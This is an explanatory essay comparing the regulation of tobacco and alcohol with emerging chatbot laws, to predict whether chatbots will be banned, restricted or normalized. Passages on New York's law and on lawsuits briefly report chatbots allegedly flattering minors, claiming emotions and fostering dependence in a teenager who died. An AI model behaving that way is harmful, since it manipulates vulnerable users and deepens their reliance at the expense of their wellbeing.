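# Will chatbots be banned, restricted or normalized? What tobacco, alcohol, guns, gambling and social media predict

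## What does it mean to ban, restrict or normalize a harmful product?

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. People use them to look things up, write, get advice and sometimes for company. Some families blame a chatbot for a child's death, and American states have started writing rules for the companies that run them, but nobody yet knows how strict those rules will be. People have had the same argument about cigarettes, alcohol, guns, gambling and social media. All of these products do harm and all have people who want them, but governments have dealt with each one differently. Comparing chatbots with them requires a shared vocabulary.

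### Three regimes

A harm-tolerance regime is one of three settled ways a society treats a product known to cause harm. A ban makes it illegal to sell or supply the product, either to anyone or to a named group such as minors. Restriction keeps the product legal but applies age limits, licences, special taxes, advertising limits or design rules to it. Normalization leaves the product under the same general law as ordinary goods, with few or no rules of its own.

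Neither the type of product nor the amount of harm it does reliably determines whether it is banned, restricted or normalized. An American hardware store can sell a kitchen knife to almost anyone, while an English shop cannot legally sell the same knife to a 17-year-old.

Most harmful products also fall under several regimes at once. An American shop may not sell beer to a 16-year-old, but with a licence it may sell taxed beer to anyone 21 or over. In Germany, a 16-year-old can buy beer but not spirits. Saudi Arabia forbids alcohol to nearly everyone. The United States banned its sale from 1920 to 1933, and some American counties still do. Whether alcohol is banned therefore depends on the buyer, the place and the time. An age limit is a ban for people below it and one of the restrictions on a legal product for everyone else.

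People who want to keep chatbots away from minors point to this pattern. The 2025 essay *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes banning certain emotionally immersive chatbots for minors and compares this to the existing age bans on tobacco, alcohol and gambling. The proposal would still let adults use these chatbots.

### A checklist

Seven questions are enough to place most products:

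1. Is it legal to sell the product to an adult?
2. Does the seller need a licence?
3. Is there an age limit?
4. Does the product carry a special tax?
5. Do its makers face limits on advertising?
6. Are there rules about how makers design it?
7. Can people whom the product injures sue the maker or the seller?

An American supermarket can legally sell a six-pack of beer, except in dry counties. The shop needs a licence, and the buyer must be at least 21 in every state. The federal government and all the states charge special taxes on beer. Advertising is the least regulated part. Federal rules prohibit misleading claims, but brewers can advertise during a football game, and the industry itself wrote most of the limits on reaching young audiences. Design rules are few, but every can has carried a government health warning since 1989. In 2010 the Food and Drug Administration warned the makers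 of canned drinks containing alcohol and caffeine that it considered the mixture unsafe, and the best-known brand then removed the caffeine. In most states, a person hit by a drunk driver can sue the bar that kept serving the driver, but a drinker who sues the brewer because beer made him drunk will generally lose.

Alcohol is therefore restricted, with fairly heavy rules for shops and fairly light ones for brewers. Coffee also contains a habit-forming drug, but it is normalized. The answer for coffee is yes to the first question and the last (in 1994 a New Mexico jury found against McDonald's over a scalding cup of coffee), and no to nearly every question in between.

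The seventh question differs from the others because makers of ordinary goods can be sued, so a product whose makers can't be sued is treated better than an ordinary one. American gun makers are in roughly this position. A product can face a licence rule and an age limit while its maker has legal protection that makers of ordinary goods lack.

The checklist also counts rules without measuring their effect. The most popular AI chatbots require users to be at least 13. Yet *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot, including more than a third of 9-year-olds. It draws on a survey of 1,211 young people by the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media. Those age limits come from the companies' own terms, but a limit set by law can be just as easy to evade if nobody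 checks users' ages.

### The legal terms

An excise tax is a tax on one kind of product, such as cigarettes or petrol, on top of any general sales tax. Governments usually charge a fixed amount per unit, such as a pack or a barrel.

Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. In the United States it rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or implicitly, where a federal law's structure and purpose show that intent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organization, distinguishes a federal "floor", which lets states set stricter standards, as the Clean Water Act does, from a federal "ceiling", which prevents them from doing so. Congress has done little about chatbots and the states have written the rules,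 but President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, as Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A federal ceiling with hardly any federal rules would come close to normalizing chatbots, whatever the states wanted.

A legal shield is a constitutional right or a statute that blocks regulation of a product or lawsuits against its makers. Examples include the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post. A federal statute that stops people from suing under state law is both a legal shield and a case of preemption.

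If the law doesn't shield a company from lawsuits, an injured person can sue it under product liability law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, she generally has to prove that the defendant commercially sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, that she was injured, and that the defect caused her injury. She does not have to prove that the company was careless. A chatbot company can dispute the first requirement by arguing that software that produces sentences is not a "product".

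The type of defect that matters most for chatbots is a design defect. A design-defect lawsuit argues that a product's design, rather than its misuse or the content it carries, caused the injury. Open Casebook, an online collection of law textbooks, reproduces the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, which says a design is defective when the seller could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative. Justia's *Design Defects Supporting Products Liability Legal Claims* gives as examples an SUV that tends to roll over when the driver swerves and a power tool whose guard has gaps wide enough for a hand. In some states the plaintiff must also show that a better design was possible, such as a guard with smaller gaps. For a chatbot, a better design might be one that ends conversations about suicide or never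 claims to miss its user.

A feature rule addresses similar functions in advance, through a statute that forbids or requires a particular function but leaves the product on sale. For example, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars companies from offering users under 18 any of twelve chatbot features. These include outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human or feels emotions, outputs that flatter the user, and the use of personal matters that the child mentioned more than twelve hours earlier. Companies can still offer these features to adults, but only after using age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. Having the user type in an adult's birthday does not satisfy the law.

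The New York law, which headline writers called a ban, is a restriction because a 15-year-old can still use a chatbot without those features. But the difference can be small. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill, AB 1064, that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behavior. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). His point was fair, because a feature rule that no company can meet is a ban in practice.

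A private right of action lets private individuals sue to enforce a law. Without one, only officials can enforce it, and they may lack the will or the money, as AARP's *Private Enforcement of Legal Rights* points out. The two biggest state laws on chatbots differ on this. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. New York's law allows larger penalties, but only the attorney general can seek them. These include up to $25,000 per violation and even the destruction of data and of algorithms trained on it.

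### Companion chatbots and general assistants

A companion chatbot is designed or marketed to act as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship. Common examples are Replika and Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. A general assistant is a chatbot offered for many tasks, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

Digital companions existed before large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. The Tamagotchi of the 1990s beeped for attention, but it followed a script, and its owner could put it in a drawer. *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend* describes newer companions, built on large language models, that can recall personal details from months before, adapt to a user's mood and carry on an unscripted conversation for as long as the user likes. General assistants run on the same technology. Much of the difference between companions and assistants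 is in how they are presented, such as giving a companion a name and a personality and having it invite the user to come back the next day.

Little prevents a person from using an assistant for company, and many people do. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Only 3% use Character.AI, while 44% use ChatGPT. Pew did not ask about Replika or the smaller companion apps, but much of the emotional use probably takes place on general assistants. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that young people also turn to chatbots when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious, as well as for homework.

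The blurred line makes survey results easy to misread. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) is often quoted for its finding that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, but it counted ChatGPT and Claude as companions whenever teenagers used them that way. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which asked about particular uses of chatbots, only 16% said they had used one for casual conversation. The surveys asked different questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but the gap is large enough that 72% should not be read as the share of teenagers with an artificial friend.

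Legislators have run into the same difficulty and have mostly resolved it by looking at what a chatbot can do. California's definition covers a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts customer service bots, video game characters that stick to the game, and simple voice-activated speakers. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that, outside these exemptions, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether the law covers it, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects makers of general-purpose chatbots to be unsure whether they are covered. New York's law is even broader. It covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", unless the system serves a narrow purpose such as customer service and cannot talk about anything else. An assistant like ChatGPT fits that description.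 The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which opposed an earlier draft, argued that the bill covered homework tutors, coding assistants and shopping tools that pose none of the harms it was meant to address.

The objection is stronger for a coding tool than for ChatGPT. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, a general assistant, had fostered a dependent relationship with their son.

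### Why the question arises now

Chatbots have spread faster than people could agree on rules for them. ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots by February 2026. Among teenagers, 77% have used an AI chatbot or companion in their free time, according to October 2026 figures from the Youth AI Safety Institute. That month, New York's governor signed the state's law and, as Levy reported, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults.

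Legal scholars also disagree about how to classify chatbots. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*, a survey of legal scholarship, lists consumer products, online platforms, medical tools, relationship-like technologies, and agents acting for their users as possible categories. Each has its own body of law. One scholar in the survey wants the Food and Drug Administration to regulate therapy chatbots as medical devices, with standards for safety and effectiveness. Another wants judges to apply product liability to AI software, and a third draws on family law, which already deals with unequal and abusive relationships.

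Companion chatbots and general assistants could end up in different regimes, and the regime for each could differ between minors and adults, as it does for beer. That leaves four cases to predict.

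## Why did cigarettes become tightly restricted but stay legal?

Some American states banned cigarettes decades before scientists proved that they kill. The historian Cassandra Tate, cited in Reason's *Welcome to the Nicotine Prohibition Era*, counted fifteen states that passed laws between 1890 and 1930 against selling, making, possessing or using them. By 1920 minors could legally buy cigarettes only in Virginia and Rhode Island. But officials rarely enforced these laws, soldiers came home from the First World War with the habit, and by the end of the 1920s most states had decided that taxing cigarettes was easier than banning them. By the time scientists had proof, nearly half of American adults smoked, and the law treated cigarettes much like any other product apart from taxes and loosely enforced age limits.

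### From proof to a warning label

Two studies published in 1950 gave strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Both used a case-control design, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham studied 684 patients with lung cancer. In London, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill used interviews to compare 709 lung cancer patients with 709 patients who had other diseases. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. Because so few men in either group were non-smokers, the amount they smoked was more revealing. About 26% of the men with lung cancer smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with about 13% of the men without it.

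Sick people may misremember their habits, so Doll and Hill then asked British doctors how much they smoked and recorded their deaths. By 1954 the deaths showed the same pattern. That January the American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, denying that anyone had proved the link and promising to pay for more research.

The US government took another ten years to reach an official conclusion. On 11 January 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health doctor, released a report by a committee that had reviewed more than 7,000 articles. The report put the average male smoker's risk of lung cancer at nine to ten times a non-smoker's.

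The public relations firm Hill and Knowlton privately advised the companies to mail a copy of the report to every citizen, so that adults who kept smoking would bear the responsibility (Kersh and Morone, 2005, *Obesity, Courts, and the New Politics of Public Health*). The executives refused, but Congress gave them much the same protection a year later.

In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, ordered cigarette companies to warn on packs and in advertisements that smoking could cause death from cancer. Congress overrode the order with a 1965 labeling law that required a milder notice, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", on packs only, and stopped the states from requiring any other. A second law, passed in 1970, strengthened the notice and banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio from January 1971. It also barred states from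 imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising and promotion. Even the broadcast ban helped the companies in one way, because most of the anti-smoking messages that federal regulators had made stations air for free since 1967 disappeared along with the advertisements.

### Why smokers kept losing in court

Smokers began suing in 1954. Over the next forty years they brought more than 800 claims, and none ended with a company paying damages.

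Jurors tended to think that smokers had chosen the risk, and legal doctrine also favored the companies. The 1965 Restatement of Torts, which preceded the one that defines design defects today, listed "good tobacco" among products that are not unreasonably dangerous merely because they can do harm. The companies also refused to settle and overwhelmed their opponents with paperwork. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds boasted in an internal memo that the company won cases by making the other side spend all its money.

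Rose Cipollone's case shows how the warning label helped the companies in court. She started smoking in the 1940s, sued after developing lung cancer, and died in 1984. In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded her husband $400,000, although it put 80% of the responsibility on her. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the second federal labeling law preempted claims that companies should have included stronger warnings in their advertising after 1969. The ruling still allowed claims of outright fraud, but the family could no longer afford the case and dropped it.

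So a law that Congress presented as a health measure gave cigarette companies partial legal protection. A federal law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human could do the same for chatbot companies if it also preempted stronger state requirements.

### Bystanders

Kersh and Morone point out that the companies' main defense, then and later, was that smoking is a free choice. This defense worked badly when the people harmed were seen as not having chosen the risk, mainly children and bystanders.

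People complained about other people's smoke before studies linked it to lung cancer. Minnesota required no-smoking areas in many public places in 1975, when the argument was mostly about comfort. In 1981 the epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported on more than 91,000 non-smoking Japanese wives he had followed for 14 years. Those married to heavy smokers died of lung cancer about twice as often as those married to non-smokers. The Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that second-hand smoke caused lung cancer, and in January 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among non-smoking Americans.

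That is a small number compared with the 440,000 or so premature deaths a year that Reason attributes to smoking as a whole. Later estimates also put the extra risk at roughly 20 to 30%, well below Hirayama's. But the rules that followed were among the strictest yet, while the risk to smokers themselves, which was many times larger, had led only to a warning label. Congress ended smoking on nearly all domestic flights in 1990. California banned it in most indoor workplaces in 1995 and in bars in 1998.

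### The documents and the state lawsuits

In April 1994 seven tobacco executives told a House subcommittee under oath that nicotine was not addictive. The following month an anonymous source sent Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, about 4,000 pages of internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. In one of them, from 1963, the company's top lawyer wrote that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The Surgeon General did not officially call nicotine addictive until 1988.

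Mississippi sued that same month to recover what it had spent treating smokers' illnesses through Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor people. The companies had defeated individual smokers in court by arguing that they chose the risk. Mississippi's suit got around that defense because the state had made no such choice. Florida went further in 1994 and passed a law that barred the companies from using smokers' choices as a defense against the state.

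The other states then filed their own suits. Liggett, the smallest of the big manufacturers, broke with the other companies and settled in 1996. Mississippi and Florida reached settlements in 1997, and Texas and Minnesota in 1998. These four settlements totaled about $40 billion. In November 1998 the remaining 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, worth about $206 billion over 25 years, which brought the total to about $246 billion.

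No jury ever ruled on the states' theory, and it may not have held up. Federal appeals courts threw out similar claims by union health funds, ruling that the funds' losses were too indirect. The companies could also argue that smokers save the state money on nursing homes by dying early. The states won because they could afford to keep suing, and because the leaked papers and the millions of pages released through Minnesota's lawsuit made the companies afraid of a trial. The papers also helped individual smokers. In 1996 a Florida jury awarded Grady Carter $750,000, and Brown & Williamson paid in 2001.

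The Master Settlement Agreement banned cartoon characters, billboards and most branded merchandise, and closed the industry's lobbying and research bodies. Congress had debated comparable limits but, as Kersh and Morone stress, passed nothing significant. But the agreement also tied the payments states received to cigarette sales, which gave the states a financial reason to keep the companies alive. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states. Dozens of state attorneys general asked the court to lower the bond. The states had recently opposed the companies, but their treasuries had become organized defenders, meaning users, firms or treasuries with enough at stake and enough organization to resist limits.

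### The 2009 Act

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug, but the Supreme Court stopped it in 2000 by five votes to four. The majority reasoned in part that drug law would have obliged the agency to ban a product as dangerous as a cigarette. Congress had passed six laws about tobacco without banning cigarettes, so the majority concluded that it could not have meant to give the FDA authority over them.

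In June 2009, Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA authority over how companies make and market cigarettes and banned fruit and candy flavors but not menthol. Under the act, the FDA can reduce nicotine in cigarettes but not to zero, and it cannot ban all cigarettes. One of the act's stated purposes is to "continue to permit the sale of tobacco products to adults".

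Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, supported the Act. Reason, which opposes most tobacco regulation, argues that Altria understood the Act's effects better than health campaigners did, because cigarettes already on the market in 2007 stayed there while newer, less harmful rivals such as e-cigarettes had to pass a strict review. The law professor Micah Berman, who is much more supportive of regulation, also concluded ten years after the Act that campaigners had expected too much from it.

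| Step in the United States | Year | Years after the 1950 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon General's report | 1964 | 14 |
| Warning labels on packs | 1966 | 16 |
| End of television and radio advertising | 1971 | 21 |
| End of smoking on nearly all domestic flights | 1990 | 40 |
| Master Settlement Agreement | 1998 | 48 |
| FDA authority over cigarettes | 2009 | 59 |

### What brought smoking down

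In 1965, 42.4% of American adults smoked (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025*, 2026). The latest official estimate is 9.1% (margin of error 8.6% to 9.7%) for 2025 (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, *Early Release of Selected Estimates*, 2026). The smoking rate had fallen to about 24% by 1998, so more than half of the decline came before the Master Settlement Agreement and before the FDA had authority over tobacco.

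Fortune (2026) credits the decline in smoking to taxes and price rises, smoking bans, public education and the fact that smoking in public became less acceptable. The evidence is strongest for price. Economists generally estimate that a 10% price rise cuts cigarette consumption in rich countries by about 4%. The Master Settlement Agreement worked partly as a tax, since the big manufacturers raised their prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed it.

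Smoke-free laws protect bystanders and also change smokers' behavior. A 2002 review of 26 studies by Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz found that in entirely smoke-free workplaces, the share of employees who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower, and the remaining smokers smoked about three fewer cigarettes a day. Advertising limits seem to work only if they are broad. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka's 2000 study of 22 rich countries found that comprehensive bans reduced smoking, while partial bans did little or nothing, probably because companies shifted their spending to the kinds of advertising still allowed.

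These effects are hard to separate. People often already dislike smoking in places that raise cigarette taxes and ban smoking in restaurants, so that dislike accounts for some of the decline in smoking.

### Why nobody bans them outright

No large country has permanently banned the sale of cigarettes to adults, even though smoking kills around 80,000 people a year in the United Kingdom alone. South Africa came closest, banning sales for almost five months during the Covid-19 lockdown of 2020. Most smokers in a University of Cape Town survey still bought cigarettes, at much higher prices. Bhutan, a tiny country that had banned tobacco for years, ended the ban in 2020 because smugglers might bring the virus across the border.

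The usual explanation is that a ban would come after millions of people had become addicted. In the United States, 9.1% of adults, or roughly 24 million people, still smoke, and many of them would look for another supplier. Governments would also lose tax revenue and have to pay for more policing.

The historian Robert Proctor, who wants to abolish cigarettes, argues that they differ from alcohol because about 90% of smokers regret ever having started. The magazine Reason counters that people can both enjoy something and regret it. British surveys put the share of smokers with this regret at three-quarters, but a smoker who wishes she had never started may still want a cigarette.

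A ban by birth year avoids much of this problem. Shops may never sell tobacco to anyone born after a set date, while older customers can keep buying it. If existing smokers are the main obstacle, this kind of ban should be much easier to pass than a general one.

The United Kingdom's law fits that prediction. From 1 January 2027, shops in all four nations may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026). A Conservative government proposed the ban in 2023, a Labour government took it up, and it became law on 29 April 2026. It is an offence to sell tobacco to anyone covered by the ban or, for adults, to buy it for them. The oldest people covered turn 18 on the day the ban takes effect, so nobody loses a right they already had. The country's 5.3 million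 smokers get help to quit, according to the government's announcement, *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026).

In December 2022, New Zealand passed a law with the same two dates, which would also have cut nicotine levels and closed about 90% of tobacco outlets. A new coalition repealed it in February 2024, before any of those measures took effect. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon warned of a black market, and his finance minister, Nicola Willis, said the tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. The law was repealed even though its birth-year ban spared existing smokers. However, the nicotine and outlet rules would have affected them, and may have lost the law more support than the ban did.

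The repeal still stands. Labour promised in August 2026 to restore the smokefree generation policy (Health Coalition Aotearoa, *Election 2026*, 2026). But the final count in the November election left Luxon's coalition short of a majority and dependent on the small centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power (Reuters, *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026).

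The Maldives is the only one of the three countries where a national ban by birth year is in force. Since 1 November 2025 nobody born on or after 1 January 2007, tourists included, may buy or use tobacco there, according to Down To Earth's *Maldives becomes first country to impose generational ban on tobacco* (2025). Eight months later parliament halved the import duty on cigarettes, which should cut the price of a pack from about $16 to about $8, as Hameed describes in *A WHO rate, unseen studies and a U-turn* (2026). Legal imports had fallen by 77.5% in 2025, and a former deputy speaker had told parliament that smuggled cigarettes outnumbered legal ones.

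The smuggling doesn't prove that bans fail, because it was already widespread when the birth-year ban began. It followed a doubling of the duty in late 2024, which affected every smoker in the country. The ban is still in place, and the oldest people it covers are 19, so it has hardly had time to fail or succeed.

Gibraltar published a bill in November 2026 with the British cut-off date, and *Experts propose lifetime ban on tobacco sales* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reported that experts in Vietnam had proposed a ban for people born from 2010. Since 2021, the town of Brookline, Massachusetts, in the United States has banned shops from selling tobacco to anyone born after 1999, and the state's highest court upheld the rule in 2024. Smokers in that group can still drive to the next town to buy tobacco. The British law will be a harder test of this kind of ban, particularly once shopkeepers have to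 refuse 30-year-olds while serving 31-year-olds.

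## Why did the United States give up its ban on alcohol?

From January 1920 to December 1933, the United States banned a drug that millions of its adults used. The Eighteenth Amendment to the Constitution prohibited making, selling, transporting, importing or exporting alcoholic drinks. The amendment passed with large majorities, and it is the only one the country has repealed.

### How the ban passed

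Temperance campaigners had been urging Americans to stop drinking since the early 19th century. After 1905 the Anti-Saloon League led the movement. It modeled itself on a business corporation, as Levine and Reinarman (1991) explain in *From Prohibition to Regulation*. It hired lawyers to write model laws and organizers to raise money, and it backed any candidate who would vote its way on liquor, regardless of his party or other views. A small bloc of single-issue voters can decide a close race, so many politicians who drank voted for the ban.

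The League did not ask its own members to give up drinking. In a 2006 article reprinted in Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, the historian Jack Blocker points out that many supporters wanted to control other people's drinking but not their own. Some state laws suited these supporters because the laws closed saloons but let people order bottles by mail.

The federal government's reliance on liquor taxes, which supplied about 30% of its revenue in 1910, had been an obstacle to a national ban. In 1913 the Sixteenth Amendment allowed a federal income tax, which meant that the government could afford to lose its liquor revenue, and the League launched its campaign for a constitutional ban the same year. Between 1919 and 1929, federal revenue from spirits fell from $365 million to less than $13 million, and revenue from beer fell from $117 million to almost nothing. The tobacco settlement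 of 1998 had the opposite effect from the income tax, since it gave the states a reason to keep cigarette makers in business.

Congress sent the amendment to the states in December 1917, eight months after the country entered the First World War. Many brewers were of German descent, and campaigners claimed their beer was weakening the will to fight. Levine and Reinarman think the war brought the amendment the final support it needed. Blocker thinks it played a minor role, because the campaigners won most of their state and congressional victories before the country entered the war, and the crucial ratification votes came after it ended. The war probably hastened a ban that was already close.

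The brewers, who had fallen out with the distillers, also expected moderate-strength beer to stay legal. But the Volstead Act, which Congress passed after the states ratified the amendment, counted any drink with more than 0.5% alcohol as intoxicating. Voters who had expected a ban on whiskey and saloons got a ban on beer as well. In 1916 the country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer, and ten years later it had no legal ones.

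### Evasion

The Volstead Act let people keep alcohol at home for themselves and their guests, doctors prescribe it and clergy use wine. People exploited all these exemptions. According to Levine and Reinarman, many Americans certified themselves as ministers or rabbis and distributed large quantities of "sacramental wine". California's grape growers shipped grapes to Chicago and New York for people to ferment at home. Tens of thousands of people ran small stills, and others drove to Canada or sailed out in lobster boats to fetch liquor.

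Gangs dominated the trade in Chicago and a few other large cities, but small producers and smugglers supplied most of the country's alcohol. This made the law much harder to enforce, because the police could not stop the supply by arresting a few big dealers.

The ban also pushed people toward stronger drinks. Beer is bulky and spoils quickly, while a gallon of spirits holds up to 15 times as much alcohol and is easier to hide. The economist Clark Warburton estimated that between 1911–14 and 1927–30, beer consumption per person fell by about 70%, while wine rose by about 65% and spirits by about 10%. A ban on the mainstream chatbots could similarly push people toward riskier ones, since anyone with a good enough computer can run a freely downloadable model with few safeguards.

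The amendment gave the federal government and the states joint power to enforce the ban. The League expected the states to do most of the work and didn't insist on enough federal money. States that disliked the law could choose to do very little to enforce it.

### The Depression and repeal

Evasion alone did not end Prohibition. In 1928, after eight years of bootlegging, voters elected Herbert Hoover, who supported the ban, over Al Smith, who opposed it. The election was an imperfect test of support for the ban, because the economy was booming and many Protestants would not vote for Smith, a Catholic. But voters had also backed the ban in several state referendums.

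The main group campaigning for repeal was the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, led by Pierre du Pont and other rich businessmen. Some of them hoped liquor taxes would reduce their income taxes. Levine and Reinarman credit the association with speeding up repeal, but Blocker argues that its message had little effect on voters until the economy collapsed.

In both accounts, the Great Depression was decisive. Prohibitionists had promised that the ban would bring prosperity, so they took some of the blame when prosperity ended. Their opponents could now argue that legal beer would create jobs and bring in tax money for struggling families. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a longtime supporter of the ban, changed sides because he feared that open law-breaking was undermining respect for all law, including the laws that protected property.

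Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933 and nine days later asked Congress to legalize weak beer to raise revenue. The beer was on sale in most of the country by 7 April. On 5 December, Utah became the 36th state to ratify the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended national Prohibition and returned control of alcohol to the states.

### Did Prohibition reduce drinking?

Illegal sellers don't report their sales, so economists have to estimate how much people drank. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used effects of heavy drinking that officials kept counting, such as deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, admissions to mental hospitals and arrests for drunkenness. They measured how closely these figures followed recorded drinking when alcohol was legal, then used that relationship to estimate drinking from the Prohibition figures.

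They estimated that drinking first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70% within several years. Their method has weaknesses because arrests depend on how strictly police enforce the law, and cirrhosis deaths fall soon after people stop drinking but can take years or decades to rise again. Using those deaths may therefore underestimate drinking in the late 1920s. Still, Levine and Reinarman gathered similar estimates, which rely partly on Warburton's.

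| Year | Spirits | Beer | Wine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 1925 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 1930 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 1935 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1950 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

*US gallons of pure alcohol a year per person aged 15 or over. Figures for 1925 and 1930 are estimates, and rows may not add up because of rounding.*

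The table also shows why people disagree about how much the law itself achieved. Total consumption barely changed when legal sales resumed in 1933, although it should have jumped if the ban had been holding drinking down. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the ban had only a modest effect and may even have increased drinking. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron) found a clearer benefit, with cirrhosis deaths falling by about 10–20%. Blocker thinks that Prohibition did reduce drinking and that the effect outlasted the law, because it raised a generation with more moderate habits. Drinking did not pass its earlier peak until the early 1970s, but people also had very little money in the mid-1930s, which by itself would have kept drinking low.

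The costs of Prohibition are easier to see than its benefits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists organized crime, corrupt officials, overloaded courts and lost taxes among the costs. Bootleg liquor could also be poisonous. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (*Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, 2020) found that when cities made alcohol legal again, deaths from accidents other than car crashes, including poisonings, fell by 11.6%. But once they counted infant deaths too, they concluded that repeal had probably harmed public health overall.

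Prohibition had some effect, but milder measures worked about as well. Warburton found that after the first three years of Prohibition, Americans drank more than they had in 1917–19, when alcohol was legal but scarce and highly taxed. Australia never banned alcohol nationally, but it tightened its rules, and its death rate from cirrhosis fell from about 9 per 100,000 people in 1912 to under 4 in 1933.

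### Licences, wholesalers and taxes

Shortly before repeal, a group of researchers funded by Rockefeller published a plan for controlling legal alcohol. They wanted each state to run its own liquor stores because they thought private sellers would always try to sell more. States that refused could license private sellers instead. One of the drafters estimated that 15 states copied the group's model law for state stores almost word for word, and that many more used its model licensing law as a starting point. Seventeen states still control the wholesale or retail trade in spirits.

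Before Prohibition, brewers had owned or financed many saloons and pressed them to sell as much as possible. The new laws therefore separated producers from sellers. In most states a brewer must sell to a licensed wholesaler, who sells to a licensed shop or bar, with exceptions for businesses such as brewpubs. Beer wholesalers owe much of their business to this rule, and their trade association is one of the biggest donors to congressional candidates.

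State rules covered opening hours, entrances, food, music and even whether customers could sit at a long bar. Bars mostly obeyed them, according to Levine and Reinarman, because a liquor licence was valuable and the state could take it away. The illegal bars of the 1920s, called speakeasies, had no licence to lose. The same may be true of chatbots, since a company with a large legal business has far more to lose from breaking a rule than an anonymous developer does.

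The alcohol taxes that returned after repeal have lasted less well, because they are fixed amounts and inflation reduces their value. The general federal rate on beer, $18 a barrel or about five cents a can, has not gone up since 1991, while consumer prices have more than doubled.

### The drinking age of 21

People who had lost relatives to drunk drivers brought about the biggest tightening of alcohol laws since repeal. In the early 1970s about 30 states lowered their drinking ages, usually to 18 or 19, around the time 18-year-olds gained the right to vote. In 1980 a drunk driver killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner in California, and her mother, Candace, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving.

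Drinkers arguably chose their own risk, but drunk driving also harmed people who had not, such as children walking along the road, and victims' parents were willing to testify to legislators. In 1984 Congress passed a law that cut federal highway money for any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Congress used money because the Twenty-first Amendment had left the regulation of alcohol largely to the states. South Dakota sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1987, and by 1988 every state had a minimum purchase age of 21.

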